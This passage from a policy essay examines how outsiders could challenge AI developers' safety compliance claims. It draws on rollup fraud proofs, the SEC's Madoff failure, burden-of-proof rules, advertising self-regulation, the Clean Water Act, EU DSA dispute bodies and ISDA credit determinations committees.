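Landis illustrates this with equal deposits for both sides, a checking cost of one twenty-fourth of a deposit, and a fraud worth 24 deposits. In the worked example, the operator behaves honestly about 70% of the time. That can't be a stable outcome, because the checker would then profit by checking every time. In the stable outcome for these payoffs, the operator cheats in one batch out of 12 and the checker skips one out of 25. Landis's broader conclusion still holds, because the operator sometimes cheats.

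Checking breaks even when one claim in twelve is false, because a check costs one twenty-fourth of a deposit and the reward for finding a false claim is half a deposit. If a check cost $30,000 and the reward were $200,000, the break-even rate would be 15%. At the same cost, a procedure that relied only on rewards could keep false claims near 1% if the reward were about $3 million.

More checkers don't necessarily solve the problem, because each can hope that another will do the work. If several find the same error, they may also have to share the reward.

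Still, people have reasons to check other than rewards. Landis notes that frequent users of a rollup may run checks to protect their own transactions, and that the dilemma wasn't yet a practical problem in 2023 because the rollups then operating didn't let outsiders become operators. Researchers may read system cards for information they need in their own work. But a challenge procedure also needs someone to read the dull parts, which these researchers may skip.

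### Testing whether anyone is looking

One remedy is for the system itself to check some results at random. Landis calculates how often it would have to do so. If a fraud brings in z and costs the operator a deposit s when caught, the operator stays honest only if the chance of a check exceeds:

> z ÷ (z + s)

If a fraud would gain 24 times the deposit the cheater stands to lose, random audits must check 96% of results to remove the expected profit, which saves very little compared with checking everything. If the penalty were as large as the gain, checking half the results would be enough. Random audits are therefore a cheap substitute for challengers only if penalties are large relative to the gain.

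Another approach is to plant errors for checkers to find. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), a system called Truebit occasionally makes participants post wrong results so that checkers have something to earn. Landis objects that checkers might look only at the participants known to plant errors, and that somebody has to pay for the deposits lost each time. An alternative is to hide small rewards that a checker can find only by doing the work properly.

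A third remedy is to fine checkers who aren't paying attention. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* mentions that Arbitrum, a large rollup, introduced "attention challenges" for this purpose. Lee (2025) works out a detailed version in *Looking for Attention*.

In Lee's design, the operator posts the root of a hash tree like those in the certificate logs. The system then decides at random whether to hold a test and picks one registered checker. That checker must quickly supply the two hashes that combine to make the root. The root doesn't reveal them, so a checker who hasn't processed the data shouldn't know them. A checker who misses the deadline pays a fine. A wrong answer starts a dispute, because either the checker or the operator must have made an error.

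If everyone else is behaving well, checkers stay attentive when:

> cost of paying attention ≤ (chance of a test ÷ number of checkers) × fine

Lee assumes that a checker spends $600 a month, or about 14 cents for every ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a fine of $498, the system needs to hold a test in only 0.28% of periods, which is about two tests every five days. Each checker would face one roughly every 25 days. (Lee's text gives 75 days, but that doesn't follow from the other figures.)

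The fine for missing a test keeps checkers attentive here, even when there is no fraud to catch. The reward for catching a fraud plays no part. Lee also finds that the result holds even if a dishonest operator can prevent a test whenever it cheats, because attentive checkers will catch the fraud anyway. However, Lee assumes that the checkers in the model are identical and rational, and that anyone paying attention always spots a fraud, whereas human readers of a 100-page system card won't be that reliable.

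A regulator could pay a few organisations to check every release and fine them if they don't, though it would make no sense to fine the general public for failing to read system cards. To test whether the reviewers had done the work, the regulator could use a test like Lee's. After a release, it could pick a reviewer at random and ask for a table that matches each test the framework requires with a result in the system card. A reviewer who had done the work would already have one. This is more practical than planting errors, because nobody wants developers to publish false safety information on purpose, and reviewers could easily spot a doctored copy by comparing it with the one online.

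The regulator can also afford to have someone check every model, whereas checking every result would defeat the purpose of a rollup. Rollups post results every few minutes, but Zhu counted only twelve developers with safety frameworks. If each released four models a year and a careful check cost $30,000, checking them all would cost about $1.4 million a year. Paid reviewers could do the routine comparisons, and open standing would still help catch errors they missed.

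### Being right and still losing

A correct challenger in a rollup can expect to win. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe how the two sides narrow their disagreement to the first step where they differ, and the system reruns only that step. This requires calculations that always give exactly the same result. Many AI calculations don't, so two computers that run the same calculation correctly can produce slightly different numbers, which the system would wrongly flag as an error.

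Most disputes about a safety framework will need a human ruling. The p in the filing formula is the chance of winning that ruling, which may be much lower than the chance of being right. Suppose a challenger is 90% sure that a claim is false, but the adjudicator upholds only one in five correct challenges and no incorrect ones. The challenger then has an 18% chance of winning, below the 23% needed to make filing worthwhile. A real example is the handling of Bernard Madoff by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

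Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) presents the findings of Kotz's investigation as the SEC's inspector general. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. One was from Harry Markopolos, a derivatives expert, and the SEC received versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including Madoff's impossibly steady returns and the unrealistic volume of options he claimed to trade.

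Markopolos worked in the same business as Madoff, though not at his firm. In his 2005 submission, the opening of which Opalesque reproduces, he wrote that he had pieced together first-hand observations, so his evidence was not purely public. Employees at another investment firm provide a better example of what anyone could have worked out. In internal e-mails that the SEC found in 2004, they used publicly available information to reason that the options exchanges had too little volume for the trades Madoff described. They also found it inconceivable that he had a partner for such trades outside the exchanges.

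In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos (2009) passed on another story to an SEC official. He had heard second-hand that a fund manager asked Madoff for his trade tickets and compared them with a feed of options prices. None of the tickets matched, and the manager withdrew his money. The method was sound because it checked Madoff's own documents against a record he didn't control.

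The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations connected with Madoff's investment business, but Kotz found that it never verified the trades through an independent third party. In 1992, its staff wanted records from the depository that holds securities for the financial industry, but got them from Madoff instead of asking the depository. During a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data, but never sent the letter because they decided reviewing the data would take too long. An expert working for Kotz concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud.

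On another occasion, an SEC official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said it had handled. The institution replied that the account had no activity in that period, and the official did nothing further. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them. The staff who received Markopolos's 2005 complaint were relatively inexperienced and doubted it almost immediately.

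Corruption doesn't seem to explain the SEC's failure to uncover Madoff's fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff influenced the staff's work. In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), Markopolos confirmed that the account of his dealings with the agency was accurate and blamed "systemic and structural incompetence".

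Markopolos also had no financial reason to persist. In his 2005 submission, quoted in Skinner (2008), he noted that no SEC reward was due to him and that he was reporting Madoff because it was right. A reward might have attracted more people like him, but it wouldn't have fixed the main problem. The SEC already had his complaint but lacked the expertise to judge it, and he couldn't make the agency check the one fact that would have settled the matter. When a challenger names an independent record that would decide the dispute, the adjudicator should have to consult it or explain in writing why not.

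This case is famous because Markopolos turned out to be right. We can't learn from it how many equally confident complaints were wrong, so it is more useful for deciding how a regulator should check a complaint than how much the regulator should trust one.

### Paying for the analysis of public facts

In his 2009 testimony, Markopolos recommended that the SEC set up a bounty programme for whistleblowers, like those at the Department of Justice and the tax authorities. The SEC now has one, which can pay for "independent analysis" as well as for inside knowledge, so someone who studies public documents and finds a violation that others have missed may qualify.

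The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue people who defraud the US government and keep a share of the money recovered, but it is less favorable to challengers who rely on public facts. Its "public disclosure bar" can block a suit if the allegations are already public. This is sensible, because the government shouldn't have to pay someone for repeating allegations it could have found in a newspaper.

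A challenge procedure based on public records has to follow the SEC's approach, because a strict ban on public information would exclude every challenge. But the False Claims Act's concern about copying is still valid. Although the test and release dates in the invented case from earlier are both public, a complaint pointing out that the test came too late is useful to the regulator only the first time someone files it.

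The reward should therefore go to whoever first makes the comparison, even if all the facts were public. If that person publishes it before filing, they should keep their claim to the reward for a while. Otherwise challengers would have a reason to keep a safety problem quiet until they had filed.

### Investors who profit from bad news

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Short sellers who find a false statement by a company can short its shares, publish the evidence and profit if the price falls. They don't need a bounty, a deposit from the company or a favourable ruling to make money.

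Short sellers are useful but risky challengers. For them, p in the filing formula would be the chance that investors believe the allegation for long enough to sell, so a short seller can profit from a false allegation if the price drops before the company answers it. Short sellers who file a challenge should have to disclose their bet, and the adjudicator should check their evidence exactly as it would anyone else's.

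Short sellers are also unlikely to cover every kind of compliance claim. They need shares they can trade and a problem big enough to affect the price. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but a late safety test would probably matter little to companies with such large advertising businesses. A company that depends almost entirely on its AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would be a more natural target once investors can trade its shares. Even then, a broken safety promise might not affect the price unless investors expected it to lead to a fine, a delay or lost customers.

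In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an open standing rule would let the Midas Project file a challenge without showing that it had been harmed. At the invented prices used here, it would lose $30,000 even if it were certain to win. With an even chance of winning, it would have to value a win at $80,000 for the challenge to be worthwhile. A regulator that wants such challenges should therefore waive the deposit and pay part of the challenger's costs in advance. It should return any deposit it does take if only OpenAI's private records could settle the matter.

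## Who must prove what when the developer holds the evidence

Even a well-funded challenger sees only what the developer has published. Suppose two developers each promised an outside hacking test before release, and each ran it a week late. Only one publishes the test date. If the challenger had to prove everything, only the developer that published the date would lose, and developers would quickly learn to publish less.

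The burden of proof includes two duties. The first is to produce evidence on a point, and it can shift between the sides during a case. The second is to persuade the adjudicator, and it usually stays with one side. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases, a fact only has to be shown to be more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

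### How claims about AI fail before trial

Courts can order a party to hand over internal documents, so an outsider should find it easier to prove a case in court than in a challenge procedure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how this works when the evidence is inside an AI system or similar software. It covers thirteen disputes or groups of related disputes, over systems such as a program that scored Houston teachers, Workday's hiring software and OpenAI's GPT models.

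The sample started with familiar cases, a casebook and news reports, then grew through citations and AI-assisted legal search. A sample chosen this way can show how claims fail but not how often they fail. Several of the cases are also ongoing.

A court will order access to the developer's evidence only if the claimant shows why it is necessary, which the claimant often can't do without seeing the evidence. Cen and colleagues call this problem the "privatization of proof". Many of the cases stalled or settled before trial because of it.

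TrueAllele is a program that analyses mixed DNA samples in criminal cases. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one refusal, *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that the defence already understood the method from patents and published articles. But the defence can't tell from a description of the method whether the code carries it out correctly.

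In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of a program's source code. The defence could justify its request by pointing to a similar program, FST, whose code contained an undocumented step that discarded some data and was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Auditors knew this only because a judge in another case had ordered FST's code released.

Even a court that can compel disclosure may not know what records exist. In a copyright suit against Meta, company witnesses denied that download logs existed, but Meta later produced them. In the dispute over Idaho's Medicaid formula, the plaintiffs obtained everything they asked for except records of accuracy and bias tests, because the state had never run any. In a Canadian visa case, the spreadsheets from the immigration department's Chinook tool were gone because the department deleted them daily.

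Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges who have to decide such requests:

1. **Asymmetry.** The judge asks whether the claimant can prove the case with the access they have, and whether they could prove it with the other side's access. The test continues only if the answers are no and yes.
2. **Justified access.** The judge compares the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if:

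> benefit of requested access ÷ its risk ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ its risk

3. **Alternatives.** The party that holds the evidence may offer something else, provided it is equally useful for proving the point and has no worse a ratio of benefit to risk.

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend on equivalent access elsewhere. The risk is what the other side could lose, weighted by how likely the loss is. If the requested access is worth $2 million and creates a risk of $1 million, its ratio of benefit to risk is 2. If the minimum access is worth $600,000 and creates a risk of $400,000, its ratio is 1.5, which is lower, so the request passes.

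These figures are invented, and in a real case both sides would dispute each one. Cen and colleagues don't report any court using the test. A challenge procedure also couldn't apply the second step, because its adjudicator can't order access.

The third step is more useful, because it lets a party that values secrecy above all else accept an adverse inference instead of opening its files. The judge in the Houston teachers' case did something similar. He held that when secret algorithms deny teachers due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and he did not order the software company to reveal its code. The school district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

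### Why silence can count as evidence

The main argument for drawing an adverse inference comes from economics, though such an inference may seem unfair because a party can have innocent reasons for saying nothing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from parties who want a particular decision and can supply verifiable information.

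Suppose a developer promised to run five safety tests, and outside firms issue a signed report for each test the developer completes. The number completed is equally likely to be anything from zero to five. The developer can withhold reports but can't forge them.

If the developer shows nothing, an adjudicator might guess that it completed 2.5 of the five tests, the average. A developer that completed three, four or five would then do better by showing its reports. Only developers with zero, one or two would stay silent, so the adjudicator should lower the guess to one. A developer with two reports now gains by showing them, which lowers the guess to a half, so a developer with one report gains by showing it too. Only a developer that completed no tests has nothing to gain from speaking. An adjudicator can reach the same result by assuming from the start that a silent developer completed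 none.

The argument depends on five premises:

- The developer can hide evidence but can't fake it.
- The adjudicator knows what evidence the developer could show.
- The adjudicator knows what the developer wants.
- The adjudicator assumes the worst when evidence is missing.
- Showing the evidence costs the developer nothing.

A challenger may have to prove hardly anything if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the parties' preferences. Milgrom and Roberts find that such a decision-maker may not need competing parties. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition between the parties generally isn't enough, although it can make up for the weakness if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

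A challenger's interests are opposed to the developer's, but the challenger can't produce the developer's missing report. It can tell the adjudicator which report should exist, which is valuable if the adjudicator doesn't know the field well.

### What secrecy does to the argument

An outside firm's signed report is hard to forge, but a developer can still mislead readers by blacking out parts of it or publishing only selected pages. The adjudicator should therefore ask for the firm's own public statement of the result, or at least its confirmation that the published extract is fair.

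Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models a system in which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and how hard that evidence is to produce depends on how the party behaved. He concludes that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice, even when it is available. On this view, a dated test report is useful if a developer that ran the test can supply it easily and one that skipped the test would find it very hard to fake.

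It is harder to know what evidence a developer could produce when its work is secret. If some honest developers never wrote a report, a developer with a damaging report can stay silent and pass for one of them. The logs in the Meta case and the missing tests in Idaho show that a court can overestimate or underestimate what a party could produce. The best remedy is to make developers say in advance which record each commitment will produce, as Zhao and colleagues require of an auditable claim, and how long they will keep that record. A developer that promised a dated report and can't produce one has then broken its commitment.

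The developer normally wants to win, but it may also worry that an answer will help a rival, a hacker or a plaintiff in another lawsuit, and its lawyers may advise silence even if it complied. The adjudicator should limit any inference from its silence to the disputed sentence. For example, if the developer won't give the date of one of five tests, that isn't evidence that it skipped the other four.

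An adjudicator needs some nerve to assume the worst when a large company withholds information it calls dangerous. A written rule on what to infer from silence helps, because the adjudicator can apply it without accusing the company of hiding something.

The most serious difficulty is that publishing evidence can harm an honest developer. Suppose challengers dispute 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. If publishing does no harm, developers answer for all 80 true claims, and silence reliably indicates a false one. If 20 of the true claims can't be defended without exposing a security weakness, 20 true claims and 20 false ones go unanswered, and presuming that unanswered claims are false is wrong half the time.

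Now suppose that a safe way to answer lets 16 of those 20 developers respond. The silent group shrinks to 24, of which 20 claims, or 83%, are false. An adverse inference is therefore only as fair as the alternatives to full publication. Often a developer can hide the dangerous part and still settle the dispute:

| What the developer wants to hide | What it can usually still publish |
|---|---|
| Working attack methods | Who ran the test, when, how many attempts they made, and the result |
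| Test questions that people could misuse or train a model on | The number and type of questions, the scoring rule and a few harmless examples |
| A security weakness it hasn't fixed | That the weakness exists, how serious it is, and when the details will follow |
| Names of staff | Their job titles and the date of their decision |

A developer should mark each redaction, give the reason for it and summarise what it removed, much as California's law already requires. A redaction shouldn't count against the developer if the remaining text answers the challenge, but if the redaction hides the fact in dispute, the adjudicator should treat that fact as missing. Some secrets can't be summarised safely and need a confidential inspection, which is outside a procedure based on public records.

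### A sequence that shifts the burden

The challenger should have to give a good reason for doubt, but shouldn't have to prove a fact that only the developer can know. A workable procedure could run as follows:

1. The challenger quotes the compliance claim and the rule behind it, and points to public evidence that conflicts with the claim or to a record that should be there and isn't. The challenger also describes an answer that would resolve the matter.
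2. The adjudicator decides whether a reasonable reader could conclude from this that the claim is false. If not, the challenge ends and the developer doesn't have to respond.
3. If the challenge passes, the developer has 15 business days to answer with evidence it can publish. The evidence must have existed when the developer made the claim.
4. The challenger has ten business days to reply. The adjudicator then decides whether the developer has shown that the claim is more likely true than not.
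5. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the adjudicator publishes a notice of the unanswered point. After five more business days, the adjudicator draws an adverse inference.

Under these rules, the developer that left out its test date gains nothing by doing so. Its framework required a test before release and its system card reported compliance, so the missing date is enough to pass the second step. The developer must then supply the date or lose.

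The ruling should distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that the developer failed to support. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (Corn, Rožman and Podržaj, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a system for ordering manufactured parts. A customer publishes a claim about a secret design, such as how much material it needs, along with a fingerprint of the design file. If the manufacturer disputes the claim, the customer must reveal the file within a set period. A customer who doesn't reveal it gives up the contract but keeps the design secret, and the result is "WITHHELD", which is separate from a finding that the claim was incorrect.

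Corn and colleagues also warn that a manufacturer might dispute a true claim just to see the design. A rival AI developer could misuse a challenge in the same way. The screening in the second step should stop some of these challenges, and the developer can refuse to disclose its evidence and accept a finding that its claim is unsupported. That finding would still harm the developer, so the adjudicator should ask only for the evidence needed to settle the quoted claim.

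A harder objection is that even honest developers can't fully prove their internal claims. Zhao and colleagues proved that a company can't confirm from its own records alone that it never broke a rule, so every such claim would fail if the adjudicator demanded certainty. The "more likely than not" standard eases this problem, because a dated approval and a credible outside witness may be enough, even though neither is conclusive. But if a developer has only its own assurance, it is accurate to call the claim "unsupported".

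That finding shouldn't lead to a fine on its own. A regulator that wants to punish a developer for lying should have to prove that the statement was false, and the developer's silence in an earlier challenge shouldn't be enough proof. The burden can reasonably fall on the developer when the question is whether readers should rely on its claim. The developer chose to make the claim or has a legal duty to report, and it can check the facts most easily.

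### Advertisers who must support their claims

US advertising has worked this way for decades. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body founded in 1971, reviews complaints that national advertisements are misleading. The advertiser must prove its claims truthful, while the challenger doesn't have to prove them false (Venable, *Advertising Law Tool Kit*, 2026). The challenger can't demand the advertiser's internal documents, because the rules don't allow formal discovery, the process by which parties to a US lawsuit obtain each other's evidence (Villafranco and Bond, *The NAD*, 2016).

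The time limits in the sequence above come from *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), the current rules of BBB National Programs, which runs the NAD. An advertiser has 15 business days to substantiate the disputed claims. If it doesn't respond, the NAD issues a press release summarising the claims and noting that the advertiser gave no substantive response. After another five business days, the NAD may refer the case to a government agency and tell the media that carried the advertisement.

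An advertiser that wants to keep data from the challenger must give the National Advertising Division (NAD) the full version, explain why the material is confidential, and affirm that it isn't public. The challenger gets a redacted copy with a comprehensive summary of the methods and results. If the advertiser omits the summary, the challenger has significant grounds for an appeal. But the challenger must let the advertiser see all the evidence it submits.

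This works partly because the NAD's lawyers read the unredacted data. According to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, summaries or excerpts of test results are unlikely to give the NAD enough information to judge whether the evidence is reliable. An adjudicator restricted to public records would often have only the summary, so it would have to leave more disputes unresolved or rule more claims unsupported.

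The NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| All disputed claims substantiated | 6 |
| Some substantiated, others modified or discontinued | 28 |
| Claims modified or discontinued | 58 |
| Closed administratively | 19 |
| Follow-up on compliance with an earlier decision | 20 |
| Referred to a government agency, including 4 after a compliance review | 12 |

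Advertisers fully defended their claims in only 6 of the 92 cases in the first three rows. This may mean that the burden is hard to meet, or that challengers choose weak advertisements. Some advertisers drop a claim instead of defending it, and the NAD then doesn't decide whether it was true.

Competitors brought 106 of the cases, public-interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. The NAD itself started the other 34. A burden of proof that favours challengers evidently doesn't attract many who have no commercial interest, even though a nonprofit may not have to pay the $8,000 to $48,000 that a competitor pays to file an ordinary case.

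AI companies already face this burden for their advertising. In 2025 the NAD reviewed claims about Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence, and in each case it found some claims supported and recommended changes to others. In one AI case, an advertiser claimed that its product raised productivity, but its study had measured only whether users felt more productive. An AI developer could make the same mistake by citing staff members' confidence in a safeguard as evidence that the safeguard worked. The NAD also expects a company to have support for an AI claim when it makes the claim, rather than run the study after someone complains.

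### Polluters who must publish the evidence

The US Clean Water Act leaves the burden of proof on the challenger but makes the respondent record the evidence before any dispute begins. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which usually limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The factory samples its own discharge and regularly files public reports of the results. If the permit allows 10 milligrams per litre and the factory reports 14, a local environmental group can prove the violation by comparing the report with the permit.

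Section 505 of the act lets people with an affected interest sue over such violations. They must first give 60 days' notice to the federal Environmental Protection Agency, the state and the alleged polluter. During that time, the polluter can fix the problem and the government can bring its own case. The government's case blocks the citizens' suit if the government pursues it diligently in court. Fines go to the US Treasury, but a court can award a successful group its legal costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. The group doesn't have to prove that the polluter intended to break the limit.

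Polluters sometimes dispute their own reported figures. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a federal appeals court refused to let a refinery escape liability by arguing that its reports contained sampling errors. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), however, another appeals court let a steel company argue that laboratory errors had inflated its reported discharges. For AI developers, a sensible middle course would be to treat a published system card as correct unless the developer proves a mistake with evidence from the time.

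The weakness of self-reporting is that an honest report can incriminate the factory that files it. Suppose truthfully reporting a violation carries a 50% chance of costing the factory $200,000, or $100,000 on average. If a false report has only a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty for lying must exceed $2 million before honesty is cheaper. The act makes knowingly false reports a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, which gives the person who signs them a personal reason not to lie. Inspectors can also take their own samples.

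Like a factory owner, an AI developer would be tempted to report false results, but would be less likely to be caught. Neighbours can test a river downstream of a factory, but nobody outside the developer can repeat a test on a model it never released. A duty to publish test results would therefore need much heavier penalties for false results than for bad ones. It would also need numerical limits like those in a pollution permit.

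In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that lie wholly in the past. That limit would be a poor fit for compliance claims, because a skipped pre-release test is always in the past by the time an outsider can read about it. A challenge procedure therefore has to cover past breaches.

### Platforms that send nothing

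If a social media platform removes someone's post in the European Union, they can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that they can also do this when a platform rejects their report of illegal content. Users pay little or nothing. The body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, and its decision isn't binding, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

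The platform often holds the main evidence. If it has deleted a post and won't supply a copy, a dispute body can't compare the post with the platform's rules. In such cases Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, rules for the user by default, so a user whose post broke the rules can still win. Default rulings are a reasonable way to stop platforms from winning by withholding evidence, but they aren't evidence that the platform's decision was wrong. A dispute body should therefore count them separately from rulings on the merits.

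Platforms have a legal duty to engage with these dispute bodies in good faith, and Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) describes platforms' practical difficulties in meeting it. Using data from 2025, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, finds that the system already provides meaningful redress, but is less effective because platforms participate and share information only to a limited extent. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, one of the dispute bodies, so they have an interest in getting more cooperation. Tar's *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (2026) reports that a study commissioned by the European Commission will examine how platforms share data.

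In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), the head of Appeals Centre Europe, calls the right to independent review revolutionary. Complaints made directly to platforms seem to be succeeding less often. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question (Arimont, 2026), cites figures from the organisation HateAid showing that 24% of internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. These figures come from one project and don't show whether the complaints were weaker or the platforms stricter.

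A default ruling isn't binding, so a platform can ignore it. An AI developer could likewise ignore an adverse inference if the only consequence were a notice on the adjudicator's website. The NAD has a stronger threat, which is to refer an advertiser to the government if it doesn't respond. A challenge procedure for AI would need a threat at least that strong to enforce its deadline.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project's quotations from OpenAI's framework and system card would be enough to shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to show that it had the safeguards in place, or publish evidence from before the release that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy and that this model lacked that autonomy. If OpenAI offered only its experts' unpublished confirmation, the adjudicator should rule that its claim of compliance is unsupported,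 but not that OpenAI broke the law.

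## Who decides, and how they are kept independent

A rule on the burden of proof helps only if the adjudicator applying it to compliance claims has the technical competence to understand the evidence and no stake in the result. The adjudicator must also be required to publish its reasons, so that both sides can see how it treated their evidence, and must have enough authority that a developer can't ignore its rulings.

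Few candidates have all of these qualities. The people who know most about advanced AI models tend to work for the companies that build them, and a body with power may have political or commercial reasons to use it selectively. For example, Google understands website certificates very well and can enforce its decisions about them, but it has acted as both complainant and judge. Two systems in finance face the same problem, and both settle disputes mainly from public information.

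### Committees that rule on defaults

A credit default swap is a contract much like insurance on a debt. The seller pays the buyer if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or certain kinds of debt restructuring. Until 2009, each buyer normally had to notify each seller of the event and cite public evidence. If one seller disputed it, the resulting delay could spread to other contracts, because many firms buy protection from one party and sell it to another.

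The market replaced this with five regional Determinations Committees, whose rulings bind the parties to every standard contract. The fullest account of them is *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review commissioned by the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

Only a party to a relevant contract, or a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers, may put a question to a committee. Most questioners stay anonymous, so they don't reveal what they have bet on. One voting member must agree to take up the question, or two if it is of general interest.

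The question must come with publicly available information that confirms relevant facts. Information qualifies if at least two public sources have published it, if it comes from the borrower or an agent for its debt, or if it appears in a court or regulatory filing. A private document from the borrower or a court counts only if someone can lawfully publish it. The committee may therefore be unable to declare a default that has occurred.

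ISDA's reviewers thought the committees lacked a good way to deal with such cases. A committee could announce that no credit event had occurred, dismiss the question or keep waiting for evidence. The reviewers proposed a "not proven" ruling, which would bind the market until someone produced better public evidence. This ruling resembles the "undecidable" verdict that Zhao and colleagues allow for claims about AI agents.

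The committees also struggle when questioners do too little work. In May 2023 someone asked whether Credit Suisse had suffered a bankruptcy credit event and attached more than a thousand pages, but was not required to identify the facts that mattered. The reviewers recommended a checklist giving the document and page for each required fact. An adjudicator of compliance claims should require the same of challengers. Otherwise, a challenger could file a 100-page system card and leave the adjudicator to find the contradiction.

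### Votes and outside review

The rules allow up to ten voting members from dealers, mostly large banks, and five from other investors. By 2024 most committees had nine dealers and three investors. Voting members in 2025 included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firms Citadel and Elliott.

At least 80% of those voting must agree to a ruling on whether a credit event has occurred. ISDA (2012) described the threshold, then 12 of 15 members, as a safeguard against either buyers or sellers of protection. On a committee of twelve, ten must agree, so three dissenters can block a ruling.

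The question then goes to three independent people with relevant experience, who hear written and oral arguments for each position. Their ruling binds the market just as the committee's would. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists the decisions that can go to such a panel, including the choice not to hold an auction to settle the contracts.

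Committees rarely need the panel. They had used it four times by April 2024, according to ISDA's reviewers, and most of their decisions are unanimous. Members couldn't reach 80% agreement on Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, for example, according to *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*, a GlobalCapital opinion piece defending the system.

The committees are also fairly quick. They received 142 questions in the five years before the review and answered about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days, though some took several months. The people the reviewers consulted generally thought the rulings were right. But nine of the organisations consulted sat on the committees, and ISDA had asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision. The review is therefore much better evidence of the committees' speed than of their accuracy.

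### Ardagh: the panel sides with the minority

A dispute over the packaging company Ardagh shows why outside review matters. In 2025 its lenders agreed to exchange some of its debt for shares and to wait longer for repayment of the rest. By 29 September, enough of them had agreed to bind the others, but the deal still had conditions to meet and didn't close until 12 November. The committee split over whether a restructuring credit event could occur before the deal was complete.

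On 15 December the external panel ruled unanimously that it could, and that it had occurred by 29 September. This had been the minority view on the committee, so a simple majority vote would have produced the opposite answer. *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (Arnold, 2025) reports that the ruling affected contracts with a gross face value of more than $3.5 billion, and that the referral was the first in almost a decade.

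Arnold's law firm, Jones Day, argued for the winning side, so his summary may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. The panel's unanimity also doesn't prove the decision was right. But the case is much like a dispute over a safety framework, because the main events were public and the two sides disagreed about what the governing text meant. Three outsiders who had heard both arguments could overrule most of the market's own experts on that kind of question.

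### Members who trade what they judge

Committee members often hold the contracts they rule on. The legal scholar Dan Awrey warned in 2015 that dealers might "vote their book", or choose the ruling that paid them most. When a lawyer raised a similar worry in GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, an ISDA spokesman replied that public votes and the supermajority requirement protected the process.

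Public votes help outsiders look for suspicious patterns. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020), for example, shows how each named member voted. But outsiders can't see how much money a member stood to make.

Since 2016, members have also had to keep written policies for managing conflicts of interest. ISDA's reviewers found these rules weak in several ways:

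- The people who cast a firm's vote may know what the firm would gain from each outcome.
- The firm's traders may try to persuade them.
- The committees' secretary doesn't check whether firms follow their policies.
- A member with a conflict normally has to vote anyway, unless it or an affiliate is the borrower in question.

Many members went further than the rules required, for instance by hiding the firm's overall position from its voters. The reviewers reported no proven case of a member voting for its own profit, but most of the regulators they interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern. One noted that the banks that manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict-of-interest policies.

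Some people told the reviewers that members were reluctant to vote with a minority because other firms had accused past dissenters of protecting their own positions. Letting interested parties judge can therefore discourage honest disagreement even if nobody votes corruptly.

The reviewers proposed adding up to three independent members, such as retired judges, with one as chair. They thought three voting together could block a supermajority, but the committee they recommended would need four. With only three, the other twelve voting members would hold exactly 80% of the fifteen votes, enough for a supermajority if they all agreed.

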